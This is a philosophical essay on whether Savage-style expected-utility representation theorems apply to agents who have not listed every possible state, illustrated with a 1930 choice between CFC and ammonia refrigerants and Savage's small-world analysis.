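# Whether expected-utility representation theorems apply to agents who have not listed every possible state

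## Representation theorems and unlisted states

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. An agent who follows it weighs how good each possible result of an option would be by how probable she thinks that result is, and picks the option with the highest weighted average, or expected utility. Much of the case for the theory rests on representation theorems. These are mathematical proofs that if an agent's preferences among options obey certain axioms (for instance, that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), then there are probabilities and utilities on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Frank Ramsey gave an early version in the 1920s. Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954, and Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a rival in the 1960s.

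Expected-utility representation theorems start from a given list of the ways the world might be, or of the results an option might have, and their axioms depend on that list. Real agents work from lists that they or the scientists of their day drew up, and these lists have gaps. It is not obvious whether a theorem about preferences over a complete list applies to an agent with a partial one, or what it would establish about her if it did.

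### States, acts, outcomes and the formula

*Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) introduces the basic terms with a traveller who has an appointment to keep. If she walks, she will arrive a little late. If she takes the bus, she will arrive early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Walking and taking the bus are her *acts*. Heavy traffic and light traffic are the *states*, ways the world might be that she can't control. The *outcome*, sometimes called the consequence, is what she gets from an act in a given state, such as arriving early with a ticket to pay for. Savage formalized these ideas by treating an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

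Two sets of numbers complete the picture. A *probability* measures how confident the agent is that a state is the actual one, and the probabilities of all the states add up to one. A *utility* measures how much she values an outcome. For an act $f$ and states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where choosing the act does not alter the probabilities of the states, the expected utility is

$$EU(f) = P(s_1)\,U(f(s_1)) + \dots + P(s_n)\,U(f(s_n)).$$

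In Bradley's example, heavy traffic has probability one-half. The bus is worth −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, and walking is worth −1 either way. The bus therefore has an expected utility of −0.5 and walking has one of −1, so the traveller should take the bus.

The expected-utility formula requires the states to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. An omitted state therefore has no term in the sum, not even one with a small weight, and the listed states share all the probability.

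### What the theorem proves, and in which direction

The proof of a representation theorem derives probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. It starts from a ranking of acts, where $f \succeq g$ means that the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$, and it assumes nothing about how strongly she believes or wants anything. If the ranking obeys the axioms, then there exist a probability function $P$ and a utility function $U$ such that $f \succeq g$ exactly when $EU(f) \geq EU(g)$. The agent need not have calculated anything or have any numbers in her head.

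Svetlova and van Elst (2014) note in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that, in the standard framework, the preference ranking determines utilities only up to a positive linear transformation. Multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. The zero and unit of the utility scale are therefore conventions, as they are for temperature, but the ratio of one utility difference to another is not.

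Bradley gives more weight to a deeper kind of non-uniqueness. Suppose an observer credits the traveller with a probability of one-quarter for heavy traffic instead of one-half, doubles all her utilities in heavy traffic and cuts all her utilities in light traffic by a third. The bus still has an expected utility of −0.5 and walking −1, and every other act also keeps its expected utility. However, the same late arrival on foot now has a different utility in each state. Savage's theorem singles out one probability function only because he represents the agent as valuing an outcome equally in every state. Her preferences do not require that representation, so the theorem does not by itself show that $P$ measures what she actually believes.

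People who appeal to representation theorems tend to conflate three claims. The first is that preferences which obey the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. This is the theorem, and it is indisputable given its assumptions.

Another claim is that a rational agent must have preferences of this kind. The theorem supports this claim only with the philosophical premise that each axiom is either a demand of rationality or a harmless technical condition. Bradley doubts that this premise can support everything decision theorists use it to support. An opponent can accept the axioms and still deny that the resulting numbers measure belief and desire, and some of the axioms are hard to defend as demands of reason. Completeness, for example, requires the agent to prefer one of any two acts or be indifferent between them, but rationality surely does not require anyone to have an opinion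 about everything.

No representation theorem implies that an agent should maximise the expected amount of some given good, such as lives saved or money. Suppose one programme will certainly save 100 lives, and another has an even chance of saving 250 and otherwise saves none. The gamble saves more lives on average, 125 against 100. But an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved will choose the safe programme, because its expected utility is 10 and the gamble's is about 7.9. She maximises expected utility but not expected lives saved. Anyone who thinks she should maximise expected lives saved needs a separate argument that the value of saving lives is proportional to their number.

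### The refrigerant example

The history of CFCs shows what can happen when a list of states is incomplete. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, the refrigerants used in the 1920s were flammable, corrosive and toxic, sometimes fatally. Around 1930 a substitute came on the market, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that du Pont sold as Freon. It reacted with almost nothing, and its inventor, Thomas Midgley, had tested its vapour on mice and birds without ill effect, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ4. CFCs Are Invented*. By 1938 Freon had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market, and CFCs later became the propellant in billions of aerosol cans.

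The confidence lasted for four decades. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock, who had been studying the compounds in the air, wrote in *Nature* that their presence constituted "no conceivable hazard". He later judged that remark completely wrong, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved*. A year after the remark, Molina and Rowland (1974) proposed in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. The ozone layer shields living things from this ultraviolet light.

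A hypothetical engineer in 1930 has to choose between CFC and ammonia, an older refrigerant. Ammonia has no downside unless it leaks, in which case the result is very bad. CFC has a small downside, perhaps its price, whatever happens. The numbers below are invented.

| | Ammonia would leak (probability 0.1) | Ammonia would not leak (probability 0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | −100 | 0 | −10 |
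| CFC | −5 | −5 | −5 |

CFC has the higher expected utility. We now add a state that nobody had listed in 1930, in which CFCs destroy the ozone layer. This state has probability $q$. Its utility is −1000 if the engineer has chosen CFC and averages −10 if she has chosen ammonia, which does not harm ozone but may still leak.

| | Ammonia would leak, CFC harmless | Ammonia would not leak, CFC harmless | CFCs destroy ozone | Expected utility |
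|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1(1 − q) | 0.9(1 − q) | q | |
| Ammonia | −100 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| CFC | −5 | −5 | −1000 | −5 − 995q |

Ammonia has the higher expected utility when 995$q$ exceeds 5, which happens when the probability of the new state is above 5/995, or about 0.5%. This threshold is a ratio of differences between utilities, so changing the utility scale does not affect it. It does depend on how bad the new outcome is. If that outcome's utility were −10,000 instead of −1000, the threshold would drop to about 0.05%, and at −50 it would rise to about 11%. The calculation also assumes that the odds of a leak among the old states stay at one to nine after the new state is added. This is a substantive assumption about how beliefs should change, although it looks harmless here.

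The engineer of 1930 need not have violated any axiom. Her preferences over the acts she could describe may have been coherent, and a representation theorem may have applied to them, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Even so, the theorem would not guarantee that she chose well. Bradley asks whether it is rational to optimise relative to the possibilities one happens to be aware of when the ones left out may turn the best course into a disaster. He regards this as the hardest problem that standard decision theory faces. He thinks the theory is inapplicable, rather than false, when an agent cannot set out her decision in full.

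An omission can also be harmless. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes the building of Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904, when imported coal was an alternative and nobody considered climate change. Considering it would have strengthened the case for the plant. So from a gap in the list alone, we can infer that the ranking might change, but not in which direction.

Being unaware of ozone loss is different from giving it a probability of zero, although the engineer's sums come out the same with $q = 0$. Svetlova and van Elst report the economist Burkhard Schipper's remark that it is nonsense to claim to assign an event probability zero because one is unaware of it, since making the claim involves thinking about the event. An agent who has considered ozone loss and ruled it out will turn down a bet on it at any price. The unaware engineer has no attitude to such a bet,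 and explaining it to her would make her aware of ozone loss. Steele and Stefánsson count this among the serious objections to modelling unawareness at all, because much of the appeal of Savage's approach was that choices could, in principle, reveal every attitude in the model.

### How a list can fall short

The ozone case involves more than one kind of gap. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, classifies gaps by whether they concern states or outcomes, and by whether the agent's list is too coarse or not exhaustive. In his example, a planner is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If the planner never thinks of a tsunami, his list of states is not exhaustive. If he thinks of a tsunami but does not consider which coast it might strike, his list is too coarse. These distinctions apply to refrigerants as follows.

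| | Too coarse | Not exhaustive |
|---|---|---|
| States | "Ammonia leaks" covers both a leak in a crowded kitchen and a leak in an empty warehouse | No state in which chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone |
| Outcomes | "Somebody is hurt" covers both a cough and a death | No outcome in which more ultraviolet light reaches the ground |

An agent can be aware of a state without being aware of the outcome it would lead to. For example, a chemist might realise that CFCs break up in the stratosphere but have no idea what that would mean for people below.

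Steele and Stefánsson call the repair of such gaps awareness growth. Their example is a tenant who wonders whether to buy a flat because her rent may go up. At first she considers two states, one in which the rent rises and one in which it does not. Then it occurs to her that the landlord might sell. This is an *expansion*, because it adds a possibility inconsistent with all those already on the list. Later she hears that interest rates may change, which would affect her if she bought. This is a *refinement*, because it splits possibilities she already had into finer ones.

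They make the difference between pure expansion and refinement exact. The agent is aware of some basic propositions, such as "rent", "buy" and "the rent rises". A possibility assigns true or false to each of them, and the agent discards the assignments she regards as inconsistent. The length of a possibility is the number of basic propositions true in it. Awareness growth is a pure expansion if the agent ends up with more possibilities and none has become longer. For example, "buy, and the landlord sells" is the same length as "buy, and the rent rises". In a refinement, the agent also ends up with more possibilities, but at least some of them are longer, such as "buy, and the rent rises, and interest rates go up".

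The ozone discovery could be either of these, depending on what the engineer's list meant. Read literally, "ammonia would leak" and "ammonia would not leak" cover every possibility, and the discovery splits each of them according to whether CFCs harm the ozone layer. But she may well have taken it for granted that CFC was harmless, so that her two states were really "ammonia would leak and CFC is harmless" and "ammonia would not leak and CFC is harmless". In that case ozone loss is an expansion, as in the second refrigerant table. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, provided that the chance of ozone loss is independent of whether ammonia leaks, but the theory is different. On the literal reading the old list was complete but coarse, while on the other the engineer was certain of something false without noticing that she had assumed it.

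Unawareness also has different causes. Dietrich calls it radical when the agent cannot, in principle, imagine or represent something, and non-radical when she has overlooked it or set it aside. Steele and Stefánsson deliberately cover both by defining an agent as aware of a possibility if she could, in the situation and without further evidence or reflection, factor it into the decision. Both a nineteenth-century industrialist who lacked the idea of a global greenhouse effect and a person who forgets to think about her health when choosing a career count as unaware. This breadth suits a theory of choice, since the agent leaves the state out of her calculation either way. The difference matters more when one asks what the agent could have done about the omission, because only the forgetful person could have corrected it by thinking harder.

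Some agents suspect that their lists of states are incomplete. Bradley calls this *conscious unawareness*. His example is a businessman who knows that new technologies may affect his investment but cannot say which. The businessman could add a catch-all state for "anything else", but he would have no idea what outcome or probability to assign to it. Lovelock's phrase "no conceivable hazard" suggests the opposite condition. Taken literally, the phrase describes what Lovelock could conceive, but he treated it as a statement about the world.

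Steele and Stefánsson argue that a theory can be useful to someone who merely suspects that her list of states is incomplete. They grant that she cannot inspect the list for missing states the way she can check her preferences for inconsistency and correct them. But she can still act on her suspicion by running experiments that may expose what she has missed, or by planning how to respond if she discovers a missing state.

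An incomplete list of states is easily confused with two other problems. In the first, the agent has listed every state but does not know the probabilities. Svetlova and van Elst observe that much of the economic literature on deep uncertainty deals only with this problem, replacing a single probability function with a set of them, or with something other than probability, while still assuming that the list of states is complete. The second is incomplete preference, where the agent cannot rank two acts and is not indifferent between them. An engineer in 1975 might have listed ozone loss but been unable to judge whether its probability was above or below 0.5%. She would then have had no settled preference between the refrigerants, though her table omitted nothing relevant. Her predecessor in 1930 had a firm preference even though ozone loss was missing from the table.

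### From given possibilities to the agent's own

In Steele and Stefánsson's view, more and more elements of decision theory have come to depend on the agent rather than the theorist. In the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, the options are lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with stated chances. The outcomes and chances are objective and the same for everyone, and only the utilities depend on the agent. Savage and Jeffrey made the probabilities depend on her too, so the theory could be used where nobody can state the chances, as with a new refrigerant. But the theorist still specified the possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson see the natural next step as letting these also depend on the agent and change as her awareness changes.

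This is a good description of what has to be relaxed, but the next step may be harder than the last. Savage and Jeffrey handed the probabilities to the agent and still offered a way to measure them, from her ranking of options. With awareness, as Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge, there is a reasonable worry that the model gains one free variable too many, which no observation of her choices could settle. The history also suggests a way of comparing the theorems, by asking of each one:

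1. What must be on the list before the theorem applies?
2. Which axiom comes under strain if something is missing?
3. What does the theorem still yield for an agent with a partial list?
4. What does it leave undetermined?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the simplest case. It requires a list of outcomes and, for each lottery, their probabilities. If the list omits an outcome, the axioms can still hold for lotteries over the listed outcomes. But completeness fails if it is taken to cover everything an option might really lead to, because the agent cannot rank a lottery with a prize she has never thought of. The theorem still yields utilities for the listed outcomes, and these stay the same (up to the usual change of scale) when she discovers a new outcome, as long as she ranks the old lotteries as before. The old ranking does not constrain the new outcome's utility, which could equally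 be −1000 or +1000. Nor does the theorem determine the new outcome's probability, since it takes probabilities as given.

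## Savage's theorem with a partial list of states

Savage's theorem yields probabilities as well as utilities, so it requires more inputs than von Neumann and Morgenstern's: a set of states, a set of outcomes, and a ranking of every function from the states to the outcomes. An agent can supply all of these without having thought of every possibility. The engineer of 1930 can satisfy Savage's axioms, which he called postulates, after making one repair, unrelated to ozone, to her list of states.

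### The seven postulates

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls any set of states an *event*. A *constant act* has the same outcome in every state. Constant acts let the agent rank outcomes. She prefers outcome $a$ to outcome $b$ if she prefers getting $a$ in every state to getting $b$ in every state.

Let $f_E\,g$ be the act that has the outcomes of $f$ if event $E$ occurs and those of $g$ otherwise, so $a_E\,b$ is a bet that yields outcome $a$ if $E$ occurs and outcome $b$ otherwise. The agent weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ *given* $E$, written $f \succeq_E g$, if she weakly prefers $f_E\,h$ to $g_E\,h$ for every act $h$. An event is *null* if she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event. The table adapts the list of postulates in Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2017).

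| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. | $f \succeq g$ or $g \succeq f$; if $f \succeq g$ and $g \succeq h$, then $f \succeq h$ |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | Preference between two acts does not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. | $f_E\,h \succeq g_E\,h$ exactly when $f_E\,h' \succeq g_E\,h'$ |
| P3 | The order of two outcomes is the same in every event that is not null. | If $E$ is not null, $a_E\,h \succeq b_E\,h$ exactly when $a \succeq b$ |
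| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes. | If $a \succ b$ and $c \succ d$, then $a_E\,b \succeq a_F\,b$ exactly when $c_E\,d \succeq c_F\,d$ |
| P5 | She is not indifferent between all outcomes. | $a \succ b$ for some $a$ and $b$ |
| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so improbable that changing either act in any one of them would not reverse her preference. | If $f \succ g$, then for every $a$ there are events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ that divide up the states, with $a_{E_i} f \succ g$ and $f \succ a_{E_i} g$ for each $i$ |
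| P7 | If she likes an act at least as much as every outcome another act could have, she likes it at least as much as that other act. The same holds with "at most". | If $f \succeq_E g(s)$ for every state $s$ in $E$, then $f \succeq_E g$; likewise with $\preceq_E$ |

If all seven postulates hold, there is exactly one probability function $P$, and a utility function $U$ that is unique up to a positive linear transformation, such that $f \succeq g$ exactly when $EU(f) \geq EU(g)$.

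The proof obtains the probabilities first. An agent who would rather stake a prize on $E$ than on $F$ counts $E$ as more probable, and P4 ensures that the choice of prize doesn't matter. This ranks events by probability but doesn't assign them numbers. P6 makes that possible by letting her divide the states into many events of nearly equal probability. For example, if she divides them into ten equally probable events and a leak is as probable as one of these, its probability is 0.1. Once she has probabilities, her preferences among gambles fix the utilities, much as they do in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

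*The Sure Thing Principle* (2022) quotes the example Savage used to motivate the sure-thing principle. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next presidential election, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he decides to buy. His reasoning is persuasive because one of the two will win. If he has overlooked a third candidate whose victory would ruin the investment, he can still obey P2 over the cases he has considered, but the argument no longer shows that he should buy.

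### The engineer and her coin

The engineer has two states, one in which ammonia would leak and one in which it would not, and three outcomes: an injury (−100), the extra price of CFC (−5) and neither (0). Nine functions map the two states to the three outcomes, but only two of them correspond to refrigerants she can buy.

P1 requires her to rank all nine acts, including odd ones such as a machine that injures somebody exactly when ammonia would not have leaked, and she can rank them by expected utility. P2 holds because, if two acts have the same outcome when ammonia would not leak, she compares them by what happens when it would. P3 holds because an injury is worse than paying extra in either state. P4 holds because she would rather bet on "no leak" than on "leak" whether the prize is avoiding an injury or avoiding the extra price. P5 is trivial, and P7 follows from the others when there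 are only finitely many outcomes.

P6 is the exception because her events are too coarse to satisfy it. She prefers CFC, at −5, to ammonia, at −10. With only two states, even her finest division includes the event "ammonia would leak". If we change ammonia's outcome in that event to "no harm", ammonia becomes perfect and her preference reverses.

P6 can be satisfied by adding coin tosses to the states. Let each state record whether ammonia would leak and the results of an endless series of tosses of a fair coin. Savage's own examples of a "world" include the tosses of an everlasting coin. The first five tosses divide the states into 32 equally probable events. Changing CFC's outcome from −5 to −100 in one of these events lowers its expected utility by 95/32, or about 3, which is less than the gap of 5 between the refrigerants. Changing ammonia's outcome to 0 in one of them raises its expected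 utility by only 10/32. So P6 holds for this pair. Four tosses would be too few, since 95/16 is about 6. Acts that are closer in value need more tosses, and an endless series has enough for every pair.

All seven postulates now hold, so the theorem applies to the engineer. It yields a probability of 0.1 for a leak and 0.9 for no leak, which leaves none for ozone loss. She chooses as if she had listed ozone loss and regarded it as null, though she has never made that judgment. Savage allowed an agent to drop states that she regards as virtually impossible, but this applies only to states she has considered.

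The coin also shows that a rich set of states need not be exhaustive. Gaifman and Liu prove a general version of this construction. They start from any finite set of states over which the agent's comparisons of events fit some probability function, and split the states repeatedly until P6 holds. Each new state is part of exactly one old state, so splitting can never introduce a possibility that the old list excluded. If we instead read the engineer's two states literally, so that each covers both ozone loss and its absence, the coin splits them only by how it lands, and she can have infinitely many states without any of them distinguishing ozone loss from its absence.

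An agent does not need probabilities for every event she can describe. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, derives expected utility and probabilities over a limited class of "risky" events. His result applies when the agent distinguishes events whose probabilities she can judge from those she cannot. It helps with events that are hard to assess, but not with events missing from her list.

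### Acts that nobody could perform

Requiring the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes can force him to rank impossible acts, though this problem wasn't apparent in the example with nine acts. In Savage's best-known example, a cook making a six-egg omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. Gaifman and Liu point out that if every outcome has a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state, then some act produces a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. The cook may be able to imagine this act, but he also has to rank it alongside his real options. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives a more serious example, in which the agent must rank the act of settling by a coin flip whether there is a nuclear attack.

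An incomplete list of states makes the ranking harder. Once the engineer learns about ozone, she has four states (leak or no leak, with CFC harmful or harmless) and at least four outcomes, because she must add damage from ultraviolet light. Leaving the coin aside, she now has 256 functions to rank instead of nine. One of them yields ultraviolet damage from a thinned ozone layer in states where the layer is intact. Her old preferences settle almost none of the comparisons between these functions.

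An act that seemed constant may also turn out not to be. In the engineer's original table, CFC yields −5 in every state, so she can use it as a fixed standard for measuring other acts. In the fuller table, it yields −5 in some states and −1000 in others.

Savage's defenders can reply that an outcome need not be a physical event, because he described consequences as states of the person. A given level of satisfaction could in principle occur in any state of the world. The cook then doesn't have to imagine getting a good six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten, but he still has to imagine what would satisfy him as much in that state, and he may have no idea.

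Gaifman and Liu offer a better reply, which does without most of the constant acts. They prove that two are enough, provided that the agent prefers one to the other and every act has only finitely many outcomes. These two acts set the 0 and 1 of the utility scale, and the agent's preferences among bets between them determine the probabilities. The agent can then measure the utility of any other outcome within an event where that outcome could occur.

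For example, a cough from ammonia fumes is possible only if ammonia leaks, which has probability 0.1. Let an injury be worth 0 and no harm be worth 1. Suppose the engineer is indifferent between these two acts:

- a cough if ammonia leaks, and an injury otherwise;
- no harm in some part of the "leak" event that has probability 0.08, and an injury otherwise.

The cough is then worth 0.08/0.1, or 0.8. She never has to consider a cough from leaking ammonia in a state where no ammonia leaks.

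This makes Savage's theory much easier to believe as an account of what an agent can rank, but it doesn't extend the theory to unlisted outcomes. An outcome receives a utility only if some act yields it in a non-null event. No act the engineer can describe in 1930 yields ultraviolet damage, so that outcome has no utility. Her two standards must also be constant across all states, including those she has missed.

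As a result of the weakening, Gaifman and Liu assign no utilities to acts with infinitely many outcomes. They accept this limit because real decisions involve finitely many options and results. Savage had considered a similar argument and rejected it because he thought it would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that mathematical convenience matters less for his system because it is meant as a foundation for subjective probability, which is a philosophical aim.

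### Why utility is bounded

In Savage's own system, acts with infinitely many outcomes force utility to be bounded, meaning that no outcome's utility is above one fixed number or below another.

Suppose there were no upper bound. We could then pick a series of ever better outcomes, with $x_1$ worth at least 2, $x_2$ at least 4, $x_3$ at least 8, and so on. Let $f$ be the act that yields $x_n$ if a fair coin first lands tails on toss $n$, which has probability $1/2^n$. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the total:

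$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(x_1) + \tfrac{1}{4}U(x_2) + \tfrac{1}{8}U(x_3) + \dots \;\geq\; 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

So $f$ is better than any single outcome. Every act yields a single outcome in each state, so by P7 $f$ is at least as good as every act. But by P3, replacing $x_1$ with a better outcome and leaving the rest of $f$ unchanged gives an act that is better than $f$, which is a contradiction. Utility therefore has an upper bound, and the same argument with the preferences reversed proves that it has a lower bound.

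This result does not limit how bad an unlisted outcome could be, because the proof covers only the outcomes in the agent's set and gives no figure for the bound. The engineer's utilities run from −100 to 0. If she discovers an outcome worth −1,000, or −1,000,000, her utilities will cover a wider range but still be bounded.

Boundedness keeps the probability of ozone loss at which ammonia becomes the better choice above zero, so no outcome is so bad that even the slightest chance of it determines the choice. But this threshold falls as ozone loss gets worse, and the postulates set no minimum for it.

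### Outcomes that hide something

Savage's answer for agents who don't know what their acts would lead to is to divide the states more finely. If the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, he should distinguish four states rather than two, so that each state specifies both whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg spoils the dish. This works for any doubt the agent can put into words. The engineer could have split her states by whether CFC makes kitchen staff ill, but not by whether its chlorine destroys ozone, a doubt she could not have put into words. Her outcome "pay the extra price" therefore covers both the case where the chlorine destroys ozone and the case where it doesn't.

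Such an outcome may make P3 and P4 fail, because these postulates require an outcome to have the same value in every state. Bradley gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance who describes the outcomes as amounts of income. Income may be worth more to her if she is sick, because she would have to pay for help, or less, because she would enjoy it less. For each outcome to have the same value in every state, she would have to include in its description everything that connects money with health, such as help from friends and relatives, public services and her state of mind. Bradley thinks people can rarely do this.

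An agent can satisfy all seven postulates even though a hidden factor affects the value of her outcomes. P3 fails only if the factor reverses the order of two outcomes. P4 can fail if the factor changes only how much better one outcome is than another, but not when there are just two outcomes, since there is then only one pair of prizes to bet with. Savage saw this problem and tried to say when it matters.

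### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage's ideal agent makes a single decision about how to live, considering every state of a fully detailed *grand world*. Nobody can do this, so people isolate smaller problems. In Savage's example, Jones must choose between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. He may treat each as a sure outcome, but the convertible is worth more if he gets a holiday somewhere warm, and the money is worth less if there is inflation. An outcome in this *small world* is therefore an act in the grand world, with uncertain results. A small-world state is a set of grand-world states.

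By definition, the agent ranks small-world acts as she would rank the corresponding grand-world acts. Savage calls a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if this ranking satisfies his seven postulates. It is a true *microcosm* if, in addition, the probabilities and utilities it yields agree with those of the grand world. The utilities always agree, which Savage found somewhat surprising. The probabilities may not. If $h$ is a better small-world outcome than $g$, the small world gives an event $B$ the probability

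$$Q(B) = \frac{P(B)\,E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)},$$

where $P$ is the agent's actual probability and $E(h-g)$ is how much better she expects $h$ to be than $g$. Unless this difference is the same given $B$ as it is overall, $Q(B)$ and $P(B)$ come apart.

Suppose there are two equally likely states. A prize is worth 10 in the first and 5 in the second because of some factor that the small world leaves out, and winning nothing is worth 0 in both. (A coin can again supply the fine events for P6.) On average the prize is worth 7.5. A bet that pays the prize in the first state has an expected utility of 5, and the same bet on the second state has one of 2.5. The small world, which treats the prize as always worth 7.5, can account for this preference only through the probabilities:

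$$Q(\text{first state}) = \frac{0.5 \times 10}{7.5} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The agent thinks the states equally likely, but the representation gives the first a probability of 2/3.

As long as she bets only for this prize, the errors in probability and utility cancel, since 2/3 of 7.5 is 5, and she ranks every bet correctly. But she can choose wrongly if she uses the inferred probability for other prizes. Suppose she can choose between something truly worth 4 in the first state and something truly worth 6 in the second. With a probability of 2/3 for the first state, the first option looks better, at 2.67 against 2. With her actual probability of one-half, the second is better, at 3 against 2. If the small world had included both kinds of prize, her preferences would have violated P4, because she would prefer to bet on the first state for a prize that loses half its value in the second, but be indifferent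 for a prize that doesn't.

A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm if two outcomes of unequal value differ by the same expected amount given every small-world event. Savage admitted that the agent could hardly check this without taking the grand world "much too seriously", but he argued that some cases are clear. For example, the numbers drawn in a lottery don't affect how much an ordinary person would value a car, so a small world built on a lottery meets the condition. He thought agents were unlikely to be deceived by a pseudo-microcosm, but saw the lack of a usable criterion as a reason for caution.

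The engineer's list of states can pass this test, even though the test is stricter than the seven postulates. Suppose that whether CFC harms the ozone layer is independent of whether ammonia leaks. An injury is 100 worse than no harm in either of her states, so the states form a true microcosm with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. But in that microcosm the utility of choosing CFC is its grand-world average, $-5 - 995q$, and not the −5 that the engineer uses. If the probability $q$ of ozone loss is 1%, this average is −14.95, and ammonia is the better choice.

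Savage's test applies to someone who has grand-world preferences and simplifies them, so it was not designed to catch this mistake. He held that a smaller world comes from neglecting distinctions between states, not from ignoring some states outright. The engineer has nothing to simplify, because she has no preferences that take account of ozone. Drechsler's thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* therefore treats a non-exhaustive set of states as incompatible with Savage's small-world representation. The theorem still describes her preferences among the acts she has listed, but she loses the assurance that her table represents the whole problem accurately, if coarsely.

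### Shafer and Binmore on the limits of the theory

Experiments had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argued that this was relevant to whether people ought to obey them, which most theorists denied. He thought Savage's argument relied on assumptions that the experiments had refuted. In his view, people construct their preferences, probabilities and small world when they face a decision, rather than having them already in place. He saw expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be a good one.

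The engineer can compare ammonia leaks with throws of a ten-sided die if she has records of many machines. But the analogy doesn't extend to a new chemical, because the gambler knows every face of the die and nobody in 1930 knew every effect such a chemical could have.

Savage could have accepted much of this. He wrote that he was unable to formulate criteria for selecting small worlds and that the selection might be a matter of judgement and experience. A supporter can add that an agent who has constructed a small world may still have inconsistent preferences within it, and that the postulates help her find the inconsistencies. I think this reply succeeds, but anyone who makes it must give up the idea that the postulates alone make an expected utility analysis authoritative, because the agent needs a separate reason to trust the small world.

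Binmore (2017) criticizes modern Bayesians for treating Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances, when Savage himself called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply it outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the difference between small and large worlds with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them.

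Savage's text supports a weaker claim than Binmore's. Savage called the task of planning one's whole life in every detail ridiculous because it is far beyond human powers. He did not say that the postulates would be wrong for someone who could do it, and he wrote that, in principle, there is no harm in using the larger of two worlds. Bradley likewise reads him as proposing a theory for grand-world problems that people may apply to small ones under certain conditions. A modern Bayesian can therefore reply that the theory remains the ideal and that small worlds approximate it.

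Whether the theory is invalid in large worlds or merely impossible to carry out there, the engineer cannot use it to take account of ozone loss. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* proposes evaluating events in large worlds by numbers that reduce to ordinary probabilities for a certain class of events, but someone must still describe an event before giving it a number.

### When a small world is good enough

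Expected utility can also fail within a small world when that world is not independent of others. Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, show that an agent who obeys Savage's postulates when she models every uncertainty need not maximise expected utility within a small world, unless the lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without independence, the best rule within the small world may be one of several non-linear models that other theorists had proposed as rivals to expected utility.

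A farmer whose harvest fails in dry years may think a dry year exactly as likely as heads on a fair coin. She may still prefer a bet that pays \$1000 in a dry year to one that pays \$1000 on heads, because the money would come when she needs it most. She appears to violate expected utility if the table of outcomes lists only money, but not if it also includes the harvest.

*Bounded rationality and small worlds* (Grant and Quiggin, 2008) compares an unaware agent with a fully aware one, who has considered every proposition. It gives two conditions that are jointly sufficient for the unaware agent's best choice, given the propositions she has considered, to be part of the fully aware agent's best choice.

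The first, *belief independence*, is that the facts she has considered are probabilistically independent of those she has not. The other is a condition on utility. The overall result must separate into a part that depends only on considered facts and choices, with utility $u_r$, and a part that depends only on unconsidered ones, with utility $u_u$. These must combine as

$$u = u_r + u_u + k\,u_r u_u,$$

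where $k$ is a constant and both $1 + k\,u_r$ and $1 + k\,u_u$ are always positive. If $k$ is zero, the two parts simply add up, and belief independence is unnecessary. Grant and Quiggin's example with a non-zero $k$ is an agent who cares about the total of two sums of money and whose attitude to monetary risk does not change as she gets richer.

The formula shows why the condition fails for refrigerants. For any fixed unconsidered fact, it turns $u_r$ into $(1 + k\,u_u)\,u_r + u_u$. This can shift and rescale the utilities of the considered outcomes, but it can't reverse their order, because $1 + k\,u_u$ is positive. Ozone loss does reverse their order, because the damage depends jointly on a choice the engineer considered and a fact she didn't. An ammonia leak has a utility of −100. CFC is better than that if the ozone layer is safe, at −5, but far worse if it isn't, at −1000.

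Grant and Quiggin extend the result to an agent who becomes aware of new propositions step by step. If the two conditions hold at every step, becoming aware of more propositions never gives her reason to regard her earlier choices as mistaken. Telling her about the missing possibilities would then only add to her work, but it may make her better off if the conditions fail.

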